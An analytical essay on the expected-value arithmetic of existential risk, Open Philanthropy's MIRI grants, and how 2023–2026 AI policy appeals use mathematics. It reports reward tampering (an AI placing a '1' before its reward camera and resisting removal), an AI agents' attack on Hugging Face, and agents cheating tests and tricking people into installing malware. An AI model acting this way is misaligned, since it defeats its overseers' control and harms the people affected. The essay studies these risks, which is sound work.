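In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom calculated what humanity would lose by dying out. He began with a case he considered conservative, in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

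Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) cites a similar estimate by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, that early searches for dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents per expected life saved. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, so a donor with $1 million can expect to save 200 people that way. On Bostrom's figures, a research institute would do as much good with the same money if it lowered the risk of extinction by 200/10¹⁶, or two chances in a hundred trillion. No evidence could show whether a grant had an effect that small.

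The calculation treats the loss of a future person's whole life as equal to the death of someone now alive. Many philosophers dispute this equivalence, but Thorstad accepts it for the sake of argument and questions how Bostrom handles survival.

### Why the level of risk cancels out

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Thomas Adamczewski and Toby Ord, one of the philosophers who wrote about flawed safety arguments. Each century that humanity survives has value *v*. Each century also carries the same chance *r* of extinction, and there is no value afterwards. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

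*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

When *r* is 20 percent, the future is worth four centuries, and when *r* is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

If a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and doesn't change the risk in later centuries, the chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, a total of *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

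The *r* cancels because a higher risk lets the project remove more danger but shortens the future in the same proportion. Halving a 20 percent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, while halving a 2 percent risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50 centuries. Both are worth half a century, and even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century.

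In this model, a project that removes a fixed fraction of extinction risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, although people who think extinction is likely usually take that as a reason to spend more on preventing it. If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5*v* when it is 0.2 percent, although a reduction of that size is probably easier to achieve when the risk is 20 percent.

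In Bostrom's example, each century contains a billion lives. If the risk stays at 20 percent a century, then surviving this century is worth five billion lives instead of 10¹⁶, and lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves an expected 50 lives instead of a hundred million. If that reduction cost $1 million, the donor would save more lives by buying bed nets.

### Whether the danger will pass

Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Bostrom's calculation credits a project with all 10¹⁶ lives, which is right only if people who escape this catastrophe then survive for about ten million centuries. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, they would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century.

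Other changes to the model matter less if risk stays high. Thorstad finds that cutting the risk by a tenth in this century and every later one would be worth only five-ninths of the present century if the risk started at 20 percent. Suppose instead that the value of a century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times the first. Cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth would then be worth 4.5 times the present century at a risk of 20 percent, and nearly 50,000 times at a risk of 0.2 percent.

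Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, which Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils. If the danger lasts *N* centuries and the future after it is worth *V*, then cutting this century's risk by *f* is worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*V*.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than *fv*. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. The table gives the value, in centuries like this one, of a 10 percent cut in risk when the present risk is 20 percent.

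| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

If risk never falls, every entry is 0.1. A donor who expects humanity to be safe in 200 years can therefore value the same project 1,600 times as highly as one who expects the risk to continue, even if they agree about the risk this century and what the project would do.

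Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or why it would lower the risk so much. He prefers an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who models a society that spends more on safety as it grows richer, because people who already have plenty gain little from consuming more. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology, not consumption, and that no country has enough reason to pay for a benefit that the whole world shares. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total risk this century at one in six and all natural risks at only one in 10,000. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will itself end the danger, for example by helping one authority manage every other risk. Donors to AI safety may care most about that possibility.

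Ord replied to Thorstad in the online discussion of *Three mistakes* that Bostrom needs only a small chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that risk will fall to the level of the safest species. The nautilus family has lasted about 500 million years, so such levels do occur. The grant only has to help people survive until risk falls, not cause the fall. Thorstad agreed that on many assumptions a one-in-a-million chance is enough for an astronomical value. He described his own work as "shedding zeroes" from the estimates, and didn't expect any single objection to refute them.

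Multiplying Bostrom's conservative figure by a one-in-a-million chance gives an expected future of about 10¹⁰ lives. Lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves about 100 people, half as many as $1 million spent on nets. The result is astronomical only if the chance is higher or the future is larger. Ord thinks the chance is much higher, and at one in a hundred the same reduction is worth a million lives. Bostrom also considers a future with 10⁵² lives, most of them software minds, and even a one-in-a-million chance of that is worth more than any charity could achieve today.

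The same assumption can reverse the ranking of more ordinary proposals. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent. One of their three models puts the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, compared with roughly $100 for the best health charities. When Thorstad assumes a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, but it hardly changes when the total risk is 1 percent.

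In a footnote, Thorstad also objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the danger and the length of the future separately and then multiplied the estimates. Ord found this objection more interesting than some of the main ones. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, with a 10 percent risk per century and a future of 10 centuries, or a safe one, with a 0.1 percent risk and 1,000 centuries. In either world, the expected loss in a given century is one century. But the average risk is 5.05 percent and the average future is 505 centuries, and multiplying those gives 25.5 centuries. The prosecutor in the Collins case made a similar mistake when he multiplied the chances of a beard and a mustache as if they were independent.

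### Pascal's mugging

Very small chances of very large gains cause trouble even when everybody agrees on the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a conversation between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks for the wallet anyway and promises to bring back much more than he takes. Whenever Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the offer.

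Suppose Pascal would give up his wallet for ten extra days of happy life, and thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word. The mugger offers 100 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 days, so Pascal should hand over the wallet if he wants to maximise expected utility. He can protect himself only if the probability he assigns to the promise falls at least as fast as the offer grows. He has a reason to lower it, since a liar can easily name a bigger number, but it is hard to justify the right rate.

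Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint and argues, from plausible claims about the long-term future, that any everyday act has some tiny chance of affecting humanity's survival. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance that the pint prevents extinction saves 100 lives in expectation.

One reply is that refusing the stranger also has tiny chances of enormous benefits. Pascal might buy a pint for somebody else, who might save the world. Similarly, a child saved by a malaria net may grow up to prevent a pandemic. The donor then needs a reason to think one tiny probability is larger than the other, and the size of the future doesn't provide one. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, and they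 discuss how much this would protect him.

Carlsmith's 5 percent probability of an AI catastrophe is far higher than Pascal's one in a quadrillion, but a single grant may change it by only a tiny amount. A single vote is also very unlikely to change an election, and people still have good reasons to vote. However, voters know how elections work, and nobody has observed a research grant preventing an extinction.

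### Karnofsky's adjustment

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky objected to donors treating a rough estimate from an explicit formula as if it were the expected value, without first allowing for how rough it was. He did not object to maximising the expected good a donor does.

Before hearing about a particular charity, a donor has some idea of how much good charities usually do, which statisticians call a prior. Any estimate of that charity's impact contains error, so it should change the donor's mind only as much as its accuracy justifies. If the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate is *X* with a typical error of *s*, the best guess combining the two is *X*/(1 + *s*²).

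| Estimate | Typical error | Best guess after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

A modest estimate with good evidence therefore counts for more than a huge one with poor evidence. If errors grow in proportion to claims, raising a claim above 1 makes it less persuasive. Karnofsky offered this as a solution to Pascal's mugging when he posted the essay on the forum Less Wrong as *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*.

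The solution assumes that the value of projects follows a bell curve, which makes a project a thousand times better than usual practically impossible before anyone has evaluated it. Real projects may vary far more. Suppose one project in 1,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing, and that evaluators recognise every good project but also wrongly praise 1 percent of the others. About one in eleven praised projects is then good, so a praised project has an expected value of about 91, far more than a reliable charity worth 1. If only one project in a million were that good, the expected value would be 0.1 and the charity would be better. Donors who disagree about long shots could therefore study how often past long shots succeeded.

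GiveWell's caution also came from checking other people's figures. *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that GiveWell staff found serious faults in a well-known set of figures for how much good aid projects do per dollar. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* considers two actions with the same calculated value, one of which rests on reasoning that the donor trusts less. The usual method treats them alike once the probabilities are settled, but GiveWell thinks the donor should hesitate more over the one based on less trusted reasoning.

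### Twelve reviewers

Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published Carlsmith's report. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000. MIRI had concentrated on mathematical research since 2013, and its researchers were trying to describe in theory how a highly reliable reasoner would work.

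Most of the work Open Philanthropy examined dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has time to prove. The billionth digit of π is fixed, but someone who cannot calculate it should probably assign each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. Another paper concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves, which is difficult because Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

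MIRI chose five papers or results that it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided the reviews of four of these among themselves, and an outside group of seven computer science professors and a graduate student did the same. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. The staff and advisers then discussed it for a day. This was probably a more thorough examination of mathematics than most funders have made for a grant of this size.

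Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one thought that few computer scientists could have written the paper about self-reference. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that solving the problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

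Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. It cited MIRI's early attention to the problem of giving AI the right values, the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review, and the possibility that the reviewers were wrong. If the research was better than it looked, supporting it could be extremely valuable, since few other funders would. This is an expected value argument with a small probability and a large stake, but Open Philanthropy expressed it only in words. Its staff thought they could justify any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one they felt "most accurately" signalled their attitude.

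### What the mathematicians disagreed about

The reviewers objected mainly to the bridge assumptions. One adviser expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, using logic where it helped, and so doubted that the paper about self-reference applied to them. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an external reviewer found MIRI's researchers smart but without "real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area and said they had looked at MIRI's other papers only casually.

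In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, conceded that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic and that people probably wouldn't be able to prove strong claims about it. He said he used logic because it was the best existing language for statements about what programs do. On rules of thumb, he replied that if they approximate something that doesn't work, they probably won't work either. He traced the disagreement to two questions that weren't about the proofs: how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without understanding its reasoning in principle, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

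Soares also said that the choice of problems relied on mathematical intuitions, which are hard to pass on to others. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, an unimpressed review was weak evidence. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30 percent chance of real progress, and expects a reviewer to be unimpressed 80 percent of the time if there is progress and 95 percent of the time if there is not. An unimpressed review lowers the donor's estimate only to 27 percent. Under the same assumptions, an enthusiastic review raises it to 63 percent, so MIRI's prediction also made any praise stronger evidence.

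### One enthusiastic review

The praise was for "Logical Induction", a 2016 MIRI paper that introduced a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to conjectures before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market where imaginary traders bet on mathematical statements. The paper's central theorem is that a computer can set the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The idea is related to the money pump, but this theorem does prove that a particular kind of reasoner avoids a particular kind of exploitation. The method is much too slow for practical use.

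Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, which raised its yearly support to two and a half times the earlier amount. One of the two main reasons was a very positive review of MIRI's logical induction work. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety who was generally considered outstanding by others in machine learning, a view that at least one of its close advisers shared. It had not previously found anyone as qualified who was as excited about the research. The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the area, so a large one would no longer look like such a strong endorsement of MIRI.

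Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally give a laboratory this much based on such a review alone. Given its advisers' opinions, it remained sceptical of the research. But it said there was now a more robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. The review had increased the probability in the argument that Open Philanthropy had already made in 2016.

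The weight a funder gives one review should depend on how many people it has asked. If each of 13 reviewers independently has a 5 percent chance of being enthusiastic about worthless research, there is about a 49 percent chance that at least one will be. Most of the earlier 12 had read different papers, and the new result may have been better, as MIRI believed. But a funder that keeps looking for a qualified reviewer who is enthusiastic should expect to find one eventually, and it can guard against this by recording how many people it consulted.

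The reviewer was well placed to judge whether the theorem was important and original. A machine learning researcher can also judge better than a logician whether the theorem might apply to real AI systems. Yet the four advisers also knew machine learning and AI safety, and their combined judgement was less favourable. A donor who heard only that a leading researcher had praised the mathematics would not know this.

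### How grants shape the research

A large grant can become a credential, as Air Force money did for game theory. Open Philanthropy worried about this in 2016, when it had made few grants in AI safety and outsiders could not tell whether a grant was a gesture of thanks or an endorsement. It published the amount of its grant to MIRI along with its doubts and MIRI's answers. The doubts help only people who read them, and applicants' websites usually list past funders without mentioning such doubts.

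Grants also determine which questions people spend years on. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, called for research proposals on making AI "robust and beneficial". In a review of the results, Open Philanthropy (2017) says it contributed $1,186,000. The institute also supported Ramana Kumar, an author of MIRI's paper on self-reference, who was trying to implement the idea in working software. Soares reported that progress was slow because the proof software needed more development. Without such support, reviewers would have had even less evidence about whether the theory worked in practice.

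In "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe overlapping communities, influenced by effective altruism and the study of existential risk, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They examine web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Money plays a role in several of these. When donors pay for prizes or forecasts, more people learn to write the kind of argument that wins funding.

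This does not show that donors caused AI safety researchers to favour formal or numerical arguments. Yudkowsky was writing about expected utility long before Open Philanthropy existed, and donors who already liked such arguments may have sought out people who made them. Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision suggests the opposite, since the funder refused MIRI a larger sum largely because it doubted the theoretical work, and it welcomed MIRI's plan to study machine learning. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed, and count the theorems, experiments and forecasts each group published over the next few years.

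## What AI policy documents cite, and who is believed

Open Philanthropy could ask a dozen specialists what they thought of a theorem before it made a grant. Legislators who hear about AI risk usually get a page of prose or an hour of testimony. If mathematics gives authority to warnings about AI, some mathematics should appear in that prose or testimony. Ten prominent appeals to governments and the public, made between 2023 and 2026, give a rough idea of how much does. They are not a representative sample, and most of the people behind them were already famous.

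### Signatures and testimony

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The organisers hoped that a short statement would make this easier.

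People who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent can both sign that sentence. The signed statement was good evidence that well-informed people were worried, but it contained none of their reasons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute used the same method for a much stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

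In July 2023 Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Bengio said he thought human-level AI might be between a few years and a couple of decades away, much sooner than he had once believed. Russell asked how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. The largest number he gave was his estimate of the benefits of human-level AI, at least $14 quadrillion. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also testified. Extrapolating from current systems, he warned that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years.

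Longer documents are similar in kind but contain more data. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), a *Science* article also by Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, argues from trends in spending, chips and training methods. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which a large panel of experts reviews the evidence for governments. The 2026 edition also tracks trends in AI capabilities. On whether people might lose control of AI, it reports that experts disagree and doesn't calculate a probability.

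### A reward signal and a ban

One proposal in the set does have a formal argument behind it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page *Science* article, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Russell and Bengio, say that developers "should not be permitted to build" sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Long-term planning agents are programs that choose plans by how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. The article also proposes mandatory reporting and controls on what developers need to build them.

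Michael Cohen, the lead author, had worked out the reasoning in technical papers. The notes to his interview on the podcast aipolicypod list two of them beside the *Science* article. In a 2022 paper, Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well things are going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The AI can't tell from ordinary experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on whatever the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the paper gets it a reward of 1, it has a reason to leave the paper there and stop anyone from removing it.

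As an invented example, suppose the box usually shows 0.5, the AI gives a probability *p* to the idea that only the camera's view counts, and running the experiment means giving up one step's reward of 0.5. If the idea is right, the AI will get 1 instead of 0.5 on each of the next *N* steps. The expected gain is 0.5 × *p* × *N*, so the experiment is worth trying when *p* × *N* is more than 1. If *p* is one in 1,000, an AI that looks 10,000 steps ahead will run the experiment, but one that looks only ten steps ahead won't.

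Cohen and colleagues keep the long-horizon condition in their policy proposal, which would ban only long-term planners. Another formal paper, by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, supports this distinction by proving that, under certain assumptions, an agent that is sealed in a room and cares only about its reward in the current episode will not end up seeking power outside the room. The summary at the head of the *Science* article also keeps the conditions that the agent plans far better than people, that someone at some point withholds its reward, and that it has the opportunity to remove humans from the process.

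That summary leaves out two other assumptions of the 2022 paper, that the agent gives up little by running the experiment and that it has no strong initial bias towards the interpretation its designers intended. In the example, the second assumption is about *p*. If training could push *p* down to one in a billion, even an agent that looked 10,000 steps ahead would leave the camera alone. Whether training can do this is the same kind of question that Turner's power-seeking theorems left open.

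Cohen and colleagues also extend the claim from agents that pursue a reward signal to long-term planners in general. A planner whose goal is to finish a bridge has no reward signal to tamper with. It may still evade control, because people might stop it before the bridge is done, but that is the argument from instrumental convergence, which needs its own support.

The case for a ban rather than a licence rests on a premise that isn't a theorem, that testing is unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. A test is dangerous if it gives such an agent a real chance to take control, and otherwise it may reveal little about what the agent would do with one. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports the first claim but counts somewhat against the second, since the evaluation did expose the behaviour. Cohen and colleagues can reply that they meant more capable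 agents, which might wait for a real chance to take control.

### An equation on its way to the press

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, contains the most mathematics in the set. In it, 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, ask whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less.

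Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do research as well as an expert, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, per day. Current models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to a working day, which works out to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

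Their supplement then models what this workforce does. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour, and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With full automation, research labour *E* is proportional to software quality *A*, so doubling software quality also doubles the labour. Averaged over three areas of AI research, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Doubling the labour therefore multiplies progress by 2^1.40, or 2.64, and harder ideas divide it by 2^1.01, or 2.01. The growth rate rises by a factor of 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Growth speeds up whenever *r* = λ/β is more than 1.

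Chan and colleagues find that, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half. The table repeats this calculation for other values of *r*, with β held at 1.01.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate by then, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 54% longer | 34 years | 2% |
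| 0.73 | 21% longer | 8 years | 18% |
| 1 | The same | 3.4 years | The same |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 11 times |
| 2.09 | 54% shorter | 8 months | About 1,000 times |

All of these values except 1 come from the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. The 90 percent intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the data for the first two are compatible with research slowing down. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, which probably makes *r* look too high, but they leave out some kinds of improvement, which may make it look too low. Like the curve behind *AI 2027*, this curve reaches infinity on a definite date, about 19 months after it starts. Chan and colleagues say in the supplement that real constraints make that impossible.

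They are careful writers, but they put these qualifications in different places. In the main text, they give the central estimates and warn that the result holds only if *r* stays that high and no other bottleneck appears. They also call the evidence on computing power mixed, because an explosion may be impossible if experiments need more and more of it as AI systems grow. The intervals are in an endnote.

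GovAI's page for policymakers, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, leaves out *r*. It describes how the feedback loop could overcome obstacles "such as diminishing returns to research labor and hard-to-automate tasks", the two for which the paper reports favourable evidence, but doesn't mention computing power. In a report for the news site Axios, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) writes that the researchers say self-improving AI "will" create an intelligence explosion, where they had written "could". But he adds that they think it far from certain, and he returns computing power to the top of the list of obstacles.

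The equation was still useful. Estimating *r* properly requires knowing how AI companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, so Chan and colleagues ask governments to make companies report it. A government can reasonably want that information whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.4. The difference matters much more for a speed limit on AI progress, which the paper also suggests considering.

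### The letter, the essay and the briefing

In late July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, but gave no figure for that risk. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

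The blogger thezvi, who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks it was deliberately vague and rightly so, because a more explicit letter would have had fewer signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the opening sentence says only that a good future "is not guaranteed". He would have told readers that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and added that a bridge would be closed at once if an engineer said as much about it. But people who put the risk at 2 percent and people who put it at 90 percent can sign the same letter only if it leaves out the number, so someone gathering signatures may want to avoid stating one.

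The letter's signatories described intense competitive pressure but included no payoff table. A journalist called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). We can't tell from the letter whether the name fits, because companies in an assurance game can feel the same pressure.

Amodei signed the letter. A month earlier he had opened an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with the hobbits of *The Lord of the Rings* trying to hurry a tree-creature who needs a whole day to say hello. The hobbits stand for AI and the tree-creature for government. In September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". He asked for outside evaluators inside the companies and for agreements on pace, first within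 the industry and then between countries. In an essay that January he had criticised the older theoretical case for a hidden assumption that an AI will pursue one narrow goal. A reader in the online discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that the supposed assumption was "a carefully argued conclusion".

On 16 September, Hinton briefed members of Congress in private at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. The physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, also spoke (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said "maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the attack a "little Chernobyl" and said forecasts of the time until superintelligence had fallen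 from 30 or 50 years to a few.

His one-year figure was soon reported with a different meaning. A Turkish newspaper report, Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, first gives it correctly, as the time left for safeguards. Further down, the report repeats the same words directly after the researchers' forecasts, so that superintelligence itself seems to be a year away. Since nobody had published a calculation for the figure, a reader could tell which version was right only by finding the original interview.

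### The ten compared

The table lists the formal content of each main argument.

| Document | Audience | Formal content | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Public, governments | None | Signatures; comparison with nuclear war |
| Russell's and Bengio's testimony, 2023 | US senators | Forecast dates; a sum for AI's economic value | Experience in the field |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | Scientists, regulators | Result of a formal argument, put into words | Limits of testing |
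| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | Scientists, governments | Extrapolation | Expert judgement |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Public, governments | None | Signatures |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Governments | Extrapolation | Review of published research |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government | None | Signatures of AI companies' staff |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Companies, governments | A trend, described in words | Experience of running a laboratory |
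| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Policymakers | Growth model; extrapolation | Companies' figures; recent incidents |
| Hinton's briefing, September 2026 | Members of Congress | Forecast dates | Hugging Face attack; his reputation |

The most common formal content is extrapolation. Nobody presented a theorem to a legislature, and none of the main arguments depends on a p(doom). Like a theorem, an extrapolation needs a bridge assumption, in this case that a system able to complete longer tasks on a test is more dangerous in the world.

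### Porter's expectation

If Porter's account of distrusted professions applies here, little-known writers on AI risk should use more mathematics than Nobel laureates. At first sight, they do. Steve Omohundro appealed to von Neumann's theorem, Alexander Turner was a doctoral student when he published his theorems on power-seeking, and MIRI worked on logic for years with little support from academic computer science. By contrast, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told Congress "maybe a year".

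Comparing Turner with Hinton isn't fair, because Turner was writing for a machine learning conference and Hinton was talking to politicians. Writers with less standing also drop the mathematics when they address the public, as Yudkowsky and Soares did in their 2025 book, and eminent scientists include some when they write something longer, as Hinton and Bengio did with Chan. Cohen used formal assumptions to make his case to specialists, then made the same case in ordinary words in *Science*. In these examples, the audience predicts the amount of mathematics at least as well as the writer's standing does. Tegmark also already had plenty of standing when he proposed the Compton constant.

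A better test would keep the audience the same, for example by comparing the written evidence that famous and unknown witnesses send to one committee. Porter's Army engineers also faced opponents who could question them, but nobody can cross-examine a one-sentence statement, and Hinton's briefing took place behind closed doors. If the AI companies or their critics start fighting specific rules in hearings and courts, scientists who now rely on their reputations may have to produce calculations.

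A proposal by Chan and colleagues is closer to Porter's story. They want governments to require standard reports on how much AI research is automated, because outsiders shouldn't have to rely on the companies' word, as they mostly do now. Anthropic, for example, says that the share of its research done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, a figure that both the paper and its summary repeat. Anthropic noted in its announcement that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The outside audits that Chan and colleagues propose would make such figures more trustworthy, though auditors and companies would still have to agree on what counts as "high-level supervision".

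### What officials say

Documents show what scientists offered to governments, not what persuaded anyone. Officials' own explanations are slightly better evidence of that. On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to agree on a verifiable framework for pacing development. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026), they cite recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They call these "a warning shot to us all" and mention no theorem or probability. They also say that coordinated pacing is likely the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe, but the only argument they give for this is the speed of events.

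Members of Congress spoke in much the same way after Hinton's briefing. Representative Ted Lieu said the Hugging Face incident showed how quickly an imagined risk can become real, according to Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. He and Representative Nathaniel Moran have proposed a law requiring developers to keep the ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. Lieu's explanation was that humans should control AI and not the reverse, and he did not reason about reward functions. Axios reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

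People don't always know or give their real reasons, and the agent's attack on Hugging Face can't be the whole explanation here. Scott Wiener, one of the five state legislators, wrote a California bill on AI safety in 2024, and Lieu was already warning about AI in 2023. The attack gave them a better example that they could use to persuade colleagues who were not yet convinced. Sanders said he sensed growing urgency in Congress, though NDTV Profit reported that AI regulation was still stalled in the Senate.

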